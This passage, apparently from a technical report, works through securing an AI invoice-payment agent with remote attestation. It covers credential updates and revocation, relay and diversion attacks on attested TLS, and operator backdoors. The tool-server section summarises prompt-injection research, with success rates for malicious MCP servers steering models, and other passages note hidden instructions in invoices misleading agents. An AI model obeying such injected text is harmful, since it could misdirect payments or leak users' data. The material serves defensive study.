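Leaving attestation optional makes sense for an agent that books meeting rooms, where a TEE might cost more than any likely mistake. Sheffer's review also points out that a company renting an agent from a vendor may have little ability to attest it or control its credentials. Requiring attestation for every agent would exclude many rented agents or encourage their vendors to label weak checks as attestation.

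Novak et al. argue for giving remote attestation a stronger role in the WIMSE architecture. The architecture cannot assume that a host reports accurately on the workloads it runs, they say, because confidential computing exists partly for people who don't trust the host. If a helper program obtains credentials for the workload, the evidence must cover the helper too. Tying a token to a key also gives little protection if an administrator can copy the key from memory. At the July meeting, a participant likewise asked that the architecture document mention remote attestation.

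The general guidance can reasonably leave attestation optional, but the bank should require it. Because a credential may omit attestation evidence, two agents could present equally valid certificates even if one authority had checked TEE evidence and the other had relied on the operator's claim. The bank should accept payment requests only from agents whose credentials come from authorities that have agreed to require TEE evidence. It should also ask those authorities to record in each credential that they checked the evidence.

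### Replacing version 1.4 with 1.5

Suppose version 1.4 of the payment core is running with a one-hour credential that expires at 11:00. Version 1.5 corrects the date error. Using mechanism C, the agent company could make the change as follows:

1. An auditor reviews version 1.5 and publishes a finding tied to its hash. The agent company and the furniture maker then sign a list that contains both versions.
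2. At 10:20, the company starts version 1.5 on a second machine. The new core creates its own key and sends its evidence to the authority.
3. The company confirms to the authority that this key belongs to the replacement. A copy that the cloud provider had started would lack this confirmation.
4. The authority issues a credential with the existing name and a start time of 11:00. It will not renew the credential for version 1.4.
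5. Shortly before 11:00, version 1.4 finishes its last payment and updates its encrypted record. The key broker releases the record's key to version 1.5.
6. At 11:00, version 1.5 begins making payments.

The bank's access rule stays the same, and only one key is valid at a time. If the key broker had accepted only the exact measurement of version 1.4, the new version couldn't have read the record of earlier payments.

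The company might keep version 1.4 on the list for another two weeks in case the new version misreads some invoices. If the company went back to 1.4 during that time, the agent would keep its name because 1.4 would still be on the list.

### Withdrawing version 1.4

The agent company has ten customers at the bank, each with its own separately named agent. Suppose five of the agents have moved to version 1.5 when a researcher reports at 14:10 the following Monday that version 1.4 can leak its signing key.

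The owner signs a new list without version 1.4, and the authority stops issuing or renewing credentials for that version. The authority must also refuse to go back to the older list, whose signatures are still valid. With mechanism B, the authority must check each attestation result against the new list, because an agent might present a favourable result that the verifier signed at 14:05.

These steps don't affect a credential that the authority issued at 14:00. It remains valid until 15:00, which leaves a thief 50 minutes to use a leaked key. Campbell and colleagues allow an optional list of withdrawn tokens, identified by their unique numbers. Kasselman and colleagues describe a service that could notify the bank of the problem, and require recipients to act without undue delay.

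If the bank uses neither, it has to block the credentials itself. It should block the five old keys rather than the five names. Version 1.5 will use the same names, so blocking them would leave each customer's agent blocked even after an upgrade.

The company must also replace any passwords and disk keys that the broker released to version 1.4, because removing a version from the list doesn't retrieve the secrets it already has. Under mechanism D, the upgraded agents would still have the signing keys that version 1.4 used, so all ten customers would need new ones. With A, B or C, each upgraded agent has made its own key, so only the five customers still on version 1.4 need to replace theirs. In either case, the bank should review payments from before the flaw became known, since somebody may have found it earlier.

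In his review, Sheffer noted that the agent guidance did not cover removing an agent's credentials when it is retired. He also wanted the guidance to cover how long to keep the agent's identifier on record, so that investigators could still interpret old logs. The July version still lists only initial issuance and later renewal as the usual phases.

### Policies that accept too much

Approving every version takes time, so the agent company may want to accept any program it has signed. The engineer's version without the purchase-order check would then qualify for the invoice agent's name. The bank would see a valid credential, and the authority would have followed its policy. When the bank reviews a policy, it should therefore consider the most harmful program that could satisfy it.

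A policy can also be too broad because the evidence doesn't distinguish one workload from another. Confidential AI encountered this problem when it added key release to its version of Kubernetes. Each confidential virtual machine runs many pods, which are groups of containers that Kubernetes manages together. The launch measurement covers the machine but not the pods, which start later. If the broker had checked only that measurement, any pod could have fetched another pod's secrets.

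Confidential AI therefore needed a separate identity for each workload. Its design treats the Kubernetes control plane, the software that assigns pods to machines, as hostile, so it couldn't rely on that software for the identity. It also couldn't get the identity from the interface that starts containers, because that interface doesn't handle pods. Timing was another problem, because a pod's secret-fetching containers run before the container that the broker needs to identify. If the invoice agent and an expense agent shared a machine, measured software there would likewise have to identify the requesting agent and add its identity to the evidence.

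### A compromised credential authority

Someone who steals the authority's signing key, or an employee who misuses it, can create a new key on a laptop without a TEE and sign a certificate for it in the invoice agent's name. The bank's software will accept the certificate, although nobody has checked a processor or a measurement. The 2025 draft by Novak and colleagues requires secure connections between the parties but doesn't explain how to recover from a stolen or misused signing key.

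Campbell and colleagues limit the damage a stolen signing key can do. Each name belongs to a trust domain, the set of names that one authority is responsible for, and a receiver must check a credential only against that domain's keys. A thief with the identity firm's key could therefore impersonate every agent the firm has named, but not the bank's own systems. To recover, the bank has to stop accepting the old signing key and install a new one through a separate secure channel, which it should set up in advance.

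The authority could also run inside a TEE, so that the bank can attest the authority and confirm that its signing key cannot leave the TEE. A public log of certificates would help the agent company notice a certificate for an unfamiliar key, though perhaps only after the thief had made a payment. For large payments, the bank can ask the agent for new evidence and check it with the bank's own verifier. The thief could not pass that check with a certificate alone, so the check seems the best protection where the bank's software supports it.

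### An agent that moves to another country

A credential can become wrong even if the agent's code hasn't changed. In their 2026 draft, Novak and colleagues give the example of a workload that moves from Germany to France while it is running. Its credential may still list "Country=Germany", which is now false, along with "Region=Europe", which is still true. The move preserves the workload's memory, including its private key, so the workload can still prove that the credential belongs to it.

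Suppose the furniture maker's contract requires its invoices to stay in Germany. The purchase-order service checks the country in the credential before it sends data. If the cloud provider moves the agent to Paris at 10:05, the service may keep sending orders there until the credential expires at 11:00. Renewal may not correct the error, because the launch measurement doesn't include the country. The authority needs a current, trustworthy source for the agent's location, and the cloud provider's records may be the only one available.

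The bank's platform policy already forbids moving a running virtual machine, so the provider would have to stop the invoice agent in Germany and start it again in France. The new instance would need a new credential, and the authority could check the location again before issuing one. This works only if the agent doesn't save its old key and credential to disk and reload them in France. If the service only needs to know that the agent is in Europe, the authority should leave the country out of the credential.

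## Tying the evidence to the connection

Before a large payment, the bank asks the agent for new evidence and checks it with the bank's own verifier. The evidence arrives over an encrypted connection, and the bank then uses the same connection to exchange data with the agent. This is safe only if the connection ends inside the machine that produced the evidence.

Suppose the bank connects to the invoice agent every morning to deliver account statements and collect payment requests, and relies on the evidence alone to recognise the agent. A thief controls a computer on the route between them. He could proceed as follows:

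1. The bank's connection ends at the thief's computer. The bank sends a nonce.
2. The thief opens his own connection to the real agent and forwards the nonce.
3. The agent returns genuine evidence that contains the nonce.
4. The thief passes the evidence to the bank, and the bank's verifier accepts it.
5. The bank sends the statements to the thief's computer.

The thief can read the statements. He can also pay himself if the bank accepts any request that arrives over the connection, but he can't forge a request if the payment core signs each one with a key named in the evidence.

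### Replay, relay and diversion

In a relay attack, the attacker presents new evidence from a genuine machine, but the evidence belongs to another connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this danger early on, with a compromised machine claiming the properties of a third system. A nonce prevents the replay of old evidence but not relay, because the attacker can forward the nonce to the genuine machine.

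In a diversion attack, the thief redirects the bank to a different machine that produces valid evidence. He might buy a server with the right processor, start an exact copy of the agent on it, and send the bank's connection there. The evidence would be new and belong to that connection, but the thief would have physical control of the machine. Any second copy of the invoice agent is dangerous because it could repeat payments, although *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion matters only if the other machine is open to physical attack.

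Some designs are vulnerable to diversion because they send evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in an IETF draft. A bank using either design would learn what kind of machine it had reached, but not whose machine it was.

### How a connection gets its keys

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to it. Every TLS connection begins with a handshake, which in the current version, TLS 1.3, works roughly like this:

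1. The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own random number and its half. Both sides can now calculate the same secret.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Each side confirms that it saw the same messages. Both then derive the keys that will encrypt the application's data.

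Here is a toy version of the key exchange, again insecure. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The bank secretly picks 4, and the agent secretly picks 3.

- The bank sends 5^4 mod 23 = 4.
- The agent sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10.
- The bank calculates 10^4 mod 23 = 18.
- The agent calculates 4^3 mod 23 = 18.

An eavesdropper sees 4 and 10, but with numbers of realistic size, he has no feasible way to compute 18 from them. The certificate's key is not used in this calculation. It only signs the result, to show who the server is.

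### A hash of the public key

The usual defence against relay is to put a hash of the server's public key in the evidence. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in confidential virtual machines, does this. Its developers describe the method in a reply to critics (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*). The server makes a new key pair for every connection and has the processor sign

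H(public key, nonce)

as part of the evidence, which the server then attaches to its certificate. The client recalculates the hash from the certificate it received and the nonce it sent.

A thief who forwards this certificate fails at step 3 of the handshake, which requires a signature made with the private key inside the TEE. If he substitutes his own certificate, its key doesn't match the evidence.

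But if the thief obtains the private key, he can perform the key exchange himself. If he picks 6, he sends the bank 5^6 mod 23 = 8 and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The bank sees the right public key, the right nonce and genuine evidence, and it shares the secret 8^4 mod 23 = 2 with the thief.

An attack on the hardware might expose the key, but there are simpler ways to lose it. The slides *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) mention bugs in the agent's code and keys that somebody supplies from outside while the agent runs. A later IETF draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), adds faulty random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return values that weren't random enough while reporting success. This might let a thief guess a key, and perhaps also the agent's secret number in the key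 exchange, in which case no kind of evidence would protect the connection.

### A value from the shared secret

The thief's two connections have different secrets. He shares the secret 2 with the bank. On his connection to the agent, he sends the same 8, and the agent calculates the secret 8^3 mod 23 = 6. If the agent's evidence contained a hash of the shared secret, it would contain the hash of 6. The bank would expect the hash of 2 and refuse the connection. The stolen key wouldn't help the thief, because he can only sign with it, and a signature can't make the two secrets equal.

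TLS has a function called an exporter for purposes like this. It derives a separate value from the connection's secrets and the messages exchanged, so both ends can calculate the value without exposing the encryption keys. The standard exporter value exists only once the handshake is complete, so evidence that contains it has to come afterwards.

The measured software inside the TEE must calculate this value itself. If a program outside the TEE could choose what the processor signs, the thief would ask for evidence containing the hash of 2.

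### Before, during or after the handshake

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence usually contains | The server's public key | A nonce and the server's public key | A value from the connection's secrets |
| What that ties it to | A key | A key and one request for evidence | One connection |
| Main attacks | Replay and diversion | Relay, if the key leaks, and diversion | Diversion, if nothing identifies the machine |
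| Main cost | The evidence may be old | Slower handshakes and changes to TLS software | The application must wait before sending data |

In *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, Sardar (2026) compares the three approaches and prefers attestation after the handshake. Evidence made before the handshake needs no change to TLS, and a server can reuse it for many clients. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a participant in the IETF discussion, argued that a short validity period might make such evidence fresh enough for some uses, given a trustworthy clock. In a formal analysis of one such design, Sardar (2025) found that the design failed the freshness goal.

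Attestation during the handshake is meant to save a network round trip. Markus Rudy, who works on Edgeless Systems' Contrast, doubted that this matters. He measured the time until the client had both a connection and the server's evidence. The median was 140 milliseconds with SEV-SNP and 1,020 with TDX, and verifying the TDX evidence took another 340. Opening a connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Rosomakho replied that a round trip takes longer between continents. This is true, but the round trip would probably still take much less time than the TDX evidence did.

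Google, Microsoft and the confidential-computing platform SCONE all attest after the handshake. The client must then send nothing confidential until the evidence has passed verification. Rosomakho suggested a layer between TLS and the application that blocks all data until then, so that developers don't have to build the wait into every program. Attesting after the handshake seems best for the bank, because it will want to repeat the check during long connections anyway and can use the same procedure each time.

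### What the formal analysis found

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested attestation during the handshake with ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin. It treats the cryptography as unbreakable and gives the attacker control of the network. They tried seven values that the server might put in its evidence:

| Value in the evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the handshake | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
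| A separate nonce for attestation | No system named |
| An "early exporter" value, available after the client's first message | No system named |
| The server's public key | No system named |
| Nonce and early exporter | No system named |
| Nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code, and Meta's updated specification |
| Nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

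The property they tested is simple to state. If a client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret x, and the server produced it on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. They checked three levels of secret:

1. the shared result of the key exchange (18 in the toy example);
2. the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake;
3. the key that encrypts the client's application data.

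Evidence that satisfies a later level also satisfies the earlier ones. Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that none of the seven values satisfied even the first level. The early exporter contains nothing from the server and, in an ordinary handshake, no secret.

Sardar and colleagues propose changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. This change would achieve the second level, but the bank's statements are protected by the third-level key, and the researchers doubt that attestation during the handshake can achieve that level on its own. The IETF group responsible for attested TLS also couldn't adopt the change under its current charter, which rules out changing existing TLS messages.

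### CVE-2026-33697

The public catalogue of software flaws lists the Cocos problem as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needs the server's temporary private key. Cocos makes a new key for each connection, so the attacker must either extract the key while the client is still waiting for the handshake to finish or be able to predict it.

That condition applies only where the evidence contains the public key. Slides by Sardar and colleagues show that when the evidence contains a nonce but not the key, as in the first two rows of the table, a relay attack needs no stolen key. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Sardar notes that the audit didn't use formal methods.

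The September 2026 draft lists 14 published entries, which cover about eight separate flaws. Three entries describe the same Cocos flaw in different catalogues, and five describe a missing link between evidence and connection in different software packages from one company, Privasys. Some of the flaws don't involve relay attacks. The most severe, with a score of at least 9, concerns Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted container images. Another, in Cocos, let a client accept AMD evidence with an empty hash field. According to the draft, another 26 are under review, with provisional scores.

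### How developers responded

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding. They argued that extracting a key from a properly configured TEE is difficult and that their protocol is secure if the key stays inside, but said that a system shouldn't depend entirely on that assumption. They planned to adopt the proposed second-level fix and then look into attestation after the handshake.

Privasys made that switch in two of its packages in September. In July, the Consortium archived its sample code and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

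Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called the core of confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest, but its point is fair. The researchers broke a way of combining evidence with TLS, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The coverage also mixed up the attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the seven tests, which concerned relay, as part of a story about diversion.

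### The case for staying inside the handshake

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, still favour attestation during the handshake. Applications would need little or no change and could identify the other party as soon as the connection opened. In the August version of the draft, the evidence contains a value derived from the first two handshake messages and the server's public key.

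Those messages include both halves of the key exchange. In the toy example, the bank sent 4 and received 8 from the thief, while the agent received 8 and sent 10. The two records differ, so the bank will reject the agent's evidence even if the thief has the signing key. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that their method resists relay as well as an exporter does. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because the value contains no shared secret.

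The answer depends on where the handshake runs. If measured software inside the TEE runs it and builds the record itself, the argument by Sheffer and colleagues looks sound. If the TLS software is outside, a thief with the key can run the bank's handshake and ask the TEE for evidence about it. An exporter value wouldn't make that arrangement secure, because the software outside would already have the keys that encrypt the data. The draft assumes that the private key originates in the TEE and never leaves, and states that the design still needs formal validation. The seven ProVerif tests don't answer the question, since none of them used this value.

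*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also relies on public data. Its system, TLSLatch, confirms that the server's half of the key exchange belongs to a live connection inside the protected machine, then puts a hash of that half in the evidence. A thief could show the bank the agent's 10, but he couldn't calculate 18 without the agent's secret 3. Neither the application nor its TLS library needs to change.

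### What the IETF group requires

The IETF group is called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Mihalcea edits its list of security goals, and people on both sides of the argument helped write it. Three of the goals matter most here:

- The evidence belongs to one specific connection, which prevents relay.
- The evidence includes an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, which prevents diversion.
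- Attestation adds to ordinary authentication and doesn't replace it.

A bank that distrusts its cloud provider has little reason to trust the machine identifier, because the provider assigns it. Participants in the group have also asked how a relying party would know which processor identifiers are legitimate. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving which organisation the machine belongs to, so that the bank could reject a server in a garage without keeping a list of every processor in a data centre.

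For the invoice agent, meeting the third goal already provides much of this protection. The thief's copy can produce good evidence, but it has no certificate in the agent's name, because the agent company never confirmed the copy's key to the credential authority. The bank should check the certificate and the evidence, and confirm that both refer to the same key. Otherwise, a thief could combine a stolen certificate with somebody else's evidence.

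### Two agents that check each other

Suppose the furniture maker also has a purchasing agent that sends new orders to the invoice agent. The purchasing agent should not reveal prices to an impostor, and the invoice agent should not accept false orders, so each has to attest to the other.

The draft by Sheffer and colleagues allows this within one handshake. Each side calculates its value from the same two messages and its own public key, so neither side's evidence can pass as the other's.

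Writing the policies is harder. If the purchasing agent's measured settings contain the invoice agent's hash and vice versa, nobody can calculate either hash without already knowing the other. Each agent can instead accept a stable name from the credential authority, or a signed list that stays outside the measurement. The measured settings then need to contain only the signer's public key.

One agent also has to reveal its evidence before the other, and during the handshake it is the server, which does not yet know who the client is. Anyone who connects could therefore learn, for example, that the server's machine has old firmware, and choose an attack that exploits it. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that the server present a verifier's result that discloses only some facts. If attestation happens after the handshake, the server can demand the client's certificate before sending any evidence.

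The ProVerif analysis covered only servers that attest, but an agent that calls a bank or a tool is the client. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses the client side and warns that a compromised client application could forward the attestation request to another machine that runs the expected software, so the evidence has to come from both the intended machine and the intended application.

### Why a chain is weaker than its links

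The agent company might divide the work among three agents, each running in its own TEE. A reader extracts the details from each invoice, a matcher compares them with the purchase order, and a payer sends the request to the bank. The matcher checks the reader's attestation, the payer checks the matcher's, and the bank checks the payer's, and all three checks pass.

The bank still knows little about the reader. The matcher checked the reader against its own policy, and may have accepted a version that the bank would refuse. The bank also can't tell whether the account number in the request came from the reader, because the evidence covers the connection between the reader and the matcher but doesn't show where a number came from once it has left that connection. The checks may also have happened at different times, perhaps Monday for the reader and Thursday for the payer.

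Forough and colleagues stress that security across several TEEs also depends on authenticated delegation and on knowing where each message came from. The agents could provide some of this by signing their results in sequence:

- r = reader's signature on (hash of invoice, extracted details)
- m = matcher's signature on (r, hash of purchase order, decision)
- p = payer's signature on (m, payment request)

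If the bank had these signatures, the data they cover, and evidence for all three keys, it could apply its own policy to every agent and trace the account number back to the reader, which would also help in a dispute. An instruction hidden in an invoice could still mislead the reader, so the payer also needs the payment core's own check of the account number.

### Tool servers

Agents also depend on tools, many of them reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server sends the agent a description of the tools it offers, but the basic protocol gives the agent no way to verify it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies two more weaknesses: a server can send the model a prompt that looks as if it came from the user, and text from one server can lead the model to misuse another server.

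In 847 attack scenarios with three older models, including GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when the tools were connected directly and 52.8% through MCP. With five servers, one of them malicious, the rate was 78.3%.

Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, has five parts:

- a signed certificate that lists what a server may do;
- an authentication code on every message;
- a label on prompts that come from a server;
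- the user's permission before data passes from one server to another;
- rejection of repeated or old messages.

AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4% and typically added 8.3 milliseconds per message. The 12.4% figure may depend on a strict setting. Under the default setting, which asks the user for permission, attacks between servers still succeeded 31.7% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 8.7% for AttestMCP, which matches its figure for blocking all data flows between servers. With that setting, agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% under ordinary MCP.

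Under AttestMCP, a company gets a certificate by proving that it controls a web domain, and an open-source developer gets one by proving control of an account where the package is published. Despite its name, AttestMCP doesn't measure any code, so the certificate shows who is responsible for the purchase-order server but not what program the server runs.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a similar scheme that his company already ships. A server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The agent's host software checks the statement before using the server, permits only listed tools, and records each decision in a log that reveals tampering. One test used Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such statement. The operator admitted it with a list of tools for reading and drafting messages. When the host received a request to delete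 everything, it refused, and the request never reached the network. Metere says the scheme doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools.

The invoice agent's measured tool list could likewise allow "read order" and leave out "edit order". The bank would then know that a misled model couldn't rewrite a purchase order to match a false invoice. To check that the purchase-order server runs the expected code, the agent would still need hardware evidence from that server, tied to the connection it uses to read orders.

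## Showing that the operator cannot read or alter a running agent

A secure connection to the right agent is of little use to the bank if somebody at either operator can look inside the agent or change it. The claim to establish is that, from the moment the invoice agent creates its signing key until it stops, neither the cloud provider nor the agent company can read its secrets or alter what it does. Six conditions all have to hold:

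1. The hardware shields the agent's memory from everything outside the TEE.
2. The measurements cover all the code and settings that can reach the secrets.
3. Somebody the bank trusts has reviewed that code.
4. The code gives the operators no way in.
5. The agent's keys and passwords originated inside the TEE, or a broker released them only to that code, and nobody else has a copy.
6. The bank's connection ends inside that TEE.

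A single failure breaks the claim. For example, if an engineer at the agent company created the signing key on his laptop and then loaded it into a perfect TEE, he could still sign payments from the laptop.

The hardware provides most of the protection against the cloud provider, but the agent company's programmers could have left themselves a way in through the code. To rule out access by the company, the bank needs a review of the code, a check for such ways in, and an account of where each key came from.

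### A list of ways in

An auditor of the invoice agent could work through this list:

| Way in | How to close it | How an outsider can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell or console | Leave login software out of the system image | Search the image for login services; try to log in to a test copy |
| Debug interfaces | Turn off hardware debugging; remove debugging tools | Check the setting in the processor's evidence; search the image for the tools |
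| Logs, crash dumps and metrics | Let out only approved messages, through a filter inside the TEE | Read the filter's rules; crash a test copy that holds a planted secret and search the output for it |
| Updates | Forbid changes to running code; start each new version separately | Look for code that downloads or loads other programs |
| Backups | Encrypt them with a key that only approved code can get | Read the key broker's release policy; try to restore a backup with an unapproved program |
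| Account recovery | Have the agent change its passwords and remove recovery options | Read the set-up code; ask each service who can reset the account |
| Calls to outside models | Send as little as possible, or require the provider to attest | Read the list of permitted addresses; record a test copy's traffic |

Operators have good reason to want some of these entrances, because they need to find out why agents crash. A design therefore needs safer replacements. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, has no remote shell or interactive debugging, according to a 2024 Apple statement quoted by Gruber (2024). The servers also lack the tools that debugging needs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that metrics and error logs must not undermine the privacy protections.

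Meta writes in the October 2026 version of its white paper on Private Processing that it has disabled remote login and console access to its confidential virtual machines. Engineers can instead send commands to a diagnostics service inside the machine, which offers a small, fixed set of commands and limits how often anyone can use some of them. The service's program is part of the measured image, so researchers can see what each command does. But the software that determines who may send commands runs outside the TEE, under Meta's control. An auditor should therefore assume that a malicious insider can send any of them.

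### Logs, crash reports and counters

In Meta's design, a text log entry can leave the TEE only if it matches an approved pattern. The filter is inside the measured image, so changing a pattern changes the measurement. Operating system logs never leave the TEE. Crash reports omit any part of the program's call record that the software can't identify, because that part might contain user data.

The one exception is the phase from launch until the machine creates its encryption key and ties it to the evidence, when all logs may leave unfiltered. The machine cannot return to this phase. An invoice agent could use the same arrangement, provided the phase ends before the key broker releases the key to the agent's payment records.

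Meta exports its services' numerical counters without filtering them inside the TEE, on the grounds that they contain no user data, though its staff review each counter. This would be too permissive for an agent company that the bank doesn't trust. A dishonest programmer could split a 256-bit signing key among eight 32-bit counters with harmless names such as "invoices read", so the auditor has to trace how the program calculates every counter it exports.

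### Updates and backups

Meta's machines load the application once, at boot. To install a new version, Meta starts new machines, sends new traffic to them, and shuts down the old ones, so nobody can use an update to access a running machine's memory.

However, an operator can still add a way in to the next version. For the invoice agent, this becomes a risk once the new version gets the key to the old version's records. Whoever controls the key broker's release policy can in effect update the agent, even if the running code blocks updates. The furniture maker or an auditor should have to sign changes to that policy too.

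Backups need a separate check because disk encryption can fail. Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a Linux format for encrypted disks. The flaws could let someone with access to the disks extract confidential data and change the contents. Meta's Private Processing avoids this problem in WhatsApp because it keeps no messages, but Meta is now bringing the system to its AI glasses. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system will protect personal data there in storage as well as during tasks.

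### Passwords that only the agent knows

The invoice agent can create its own signing key, but it may also need an account with a service that accepts only passwords. If an employee of the agent company opened the account, he knows the first password. Even after the agent changes it, he may be able to reset it through the "forgot password" link.

Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built an agent in 2024 to show how to remove such access. The agent, TEE_HEE, posted on X (formerly Twitter) every 30 minutes. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates its launch to 29 October. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes how the program took over its accounts from inside an Intel TDX virtual machine:

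1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account. It confirmed that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated.
2. It logged in to the X account, set a new password there too, and linked the account to that email address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended every other session.
4. It then produced evidence containing the account's name.

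The measured program produced this evidence only after taking over the account, so the evidence showed that the earlier steps had succeeded. The virtual machine had no remote login, and anyone could inspect the published source code. The post still has "TODO" in place of three links to supporting material, although it links to the code and the measurement elsewhere.

The developers also set the program to print the passwords to a log after seven days, so that an administrator could recover the account or move it to another agent. By that rule, TEE_HEE's exclusive control ended around 5 November 2024. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but a payment agent with such a timer would stop meeting the fifth condition once the timer expired.

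TEE_HEE shut out its developers, but X or the email provider could still have given the account to someone else. Business software often has an administrator who can reset anyone's password. For the invoice agent's accounting system, that administrator should be the furniture maker, not the agent company.

### Calls to outside models

TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the attested environment. The developers reached it through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, and acknowledged that they relied on OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. A dishonest intermediary could have written the posts itself, and the attestation evidence would still have been valid.

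If the invoice agent sends an invoice to an outside model, the model's provider can read it. The provider may promise to delete the invoice immediately, but the agent's evidence can't show that the provider does so. If neither a contract nor attestation from the provider is enough for the bank, the agent can remove names and account numbers before sending the invoice.

Even a model inside the TEE can send data out through a tool. In Private Processing, a model can write a web search query from a user's conversation and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can see the queries or turn the feature off. Each query can have 100 characters, with at most five queries per request, so as many as

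5 × 100 = 500 characters

can leave. An international bank account number has at most 34. Elsewhere in the white paper, Meta states that these features share no data with anyone else, so a malicious instruction in a message can't expose data to outsiders. Web search seems to be an exception to that statement.

### What outsiders can check in three real systems

Apple promised in 2024 to publish the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute. Willison (2024) quotes the promise and highlights that users' devices enforce it by sending data only to servers running software on the public list. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also pays researchers who find flaws, with a top reward of $1 million for running code of their choice with any permissions.

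The system originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. This puts Apple in a similar position to the agent company, with Google as the cloud provider. Besides using the TEE to exclude Google, Apple wants researchers to be able to check the host's software and firmware, and it keeps a ledger of every machine. For components that could leak user data, evidence must come from the chips of at least two independent vendors. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys, much as the invoice agent's payment core would.

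Apple announced that these protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so a customer should check which are now active. Apple also keeps complete control of the software. Its devices trust any version it approves and publishes, so outsiders can detect a bad version but can't stop Apple from releasing it.

Meta commissioned two outside reviews of Private Processing. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the first. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or keep it afterwards. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 reported problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones open, explaining why.

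Two of the partly fixed problems were serious. First, outsiders could not rebuild the system images from source code, so they could not fully confirm what was running by reading the source. Second, the evidence did not prove that a processor belonged to Meta. Meta now publishes the identities of its processors, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with the processors.

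The review did not cover log filtering, which was then only a proposal. The second review, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), did cover logging and metrics. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, it found 21 more problems, for a total of 49. Both reviews began in early 2025, so readers cannot rely on either to cover everything in the system that Meta described in October 2026.

| | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | TEE_HEE |
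|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | Images of production software | Programs, if Meta considers the researcher eligible; not models or system prompts | Source code |
| What checks the running version | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | Anyone who chooses to check the evidence |
| Who can introduce a new version | Apple | Meta | Nobody for seven days, then the administrator |
| Main gap for an outsider | Apple approves its own software | Images that outsiders could not fully rebuild; private prompts | An outside model with no attestation |

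Meta's app accepts only versions that the internet company Cloudflare has logged and signed. Meta describes the log as a simple list without a Merkle tree, so outsiders depend on Cloudflare to maintain it honestly. In response to the reviewers, Meta said that an attack would require both companies to cooperate.

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) doubt that this technology suits private messages. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and start from the principle that only the participants should be able to read a conversation. Ordinary encrypted messaging uses mathematics to support that principle, while Private Processing also requires trust in chips, code and reviewers. The objection is weaker for the invoice agent, because its alternative is an ordinary rented server that both operators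 can read.

### Code the bank may not read

The agent company may refuse to publish its code, and this secrecy sometimes protects the customer. If a dishonest supplier knew that the agent checked only invoices above €2,000 for fraud, he would send invoices for €1,990. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes the same problem with research grants, where applicants who knew the scoring rules could write proposals to suit them.

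The bank can then rely on an audit tied to the program's hash, which might work as follows:

1. The agent company gives the auditor the source code under a confidentiality agreement.
2. The auditor builds the program and calculates its measurement.
3. She works through the list of ways in, and tests copies with planted secrets.
4. She signs a statement containing the measurement, what she examined, what she left out, and what she found.
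5. The bank's verifier accepts only measurements with a satisfactory statement.

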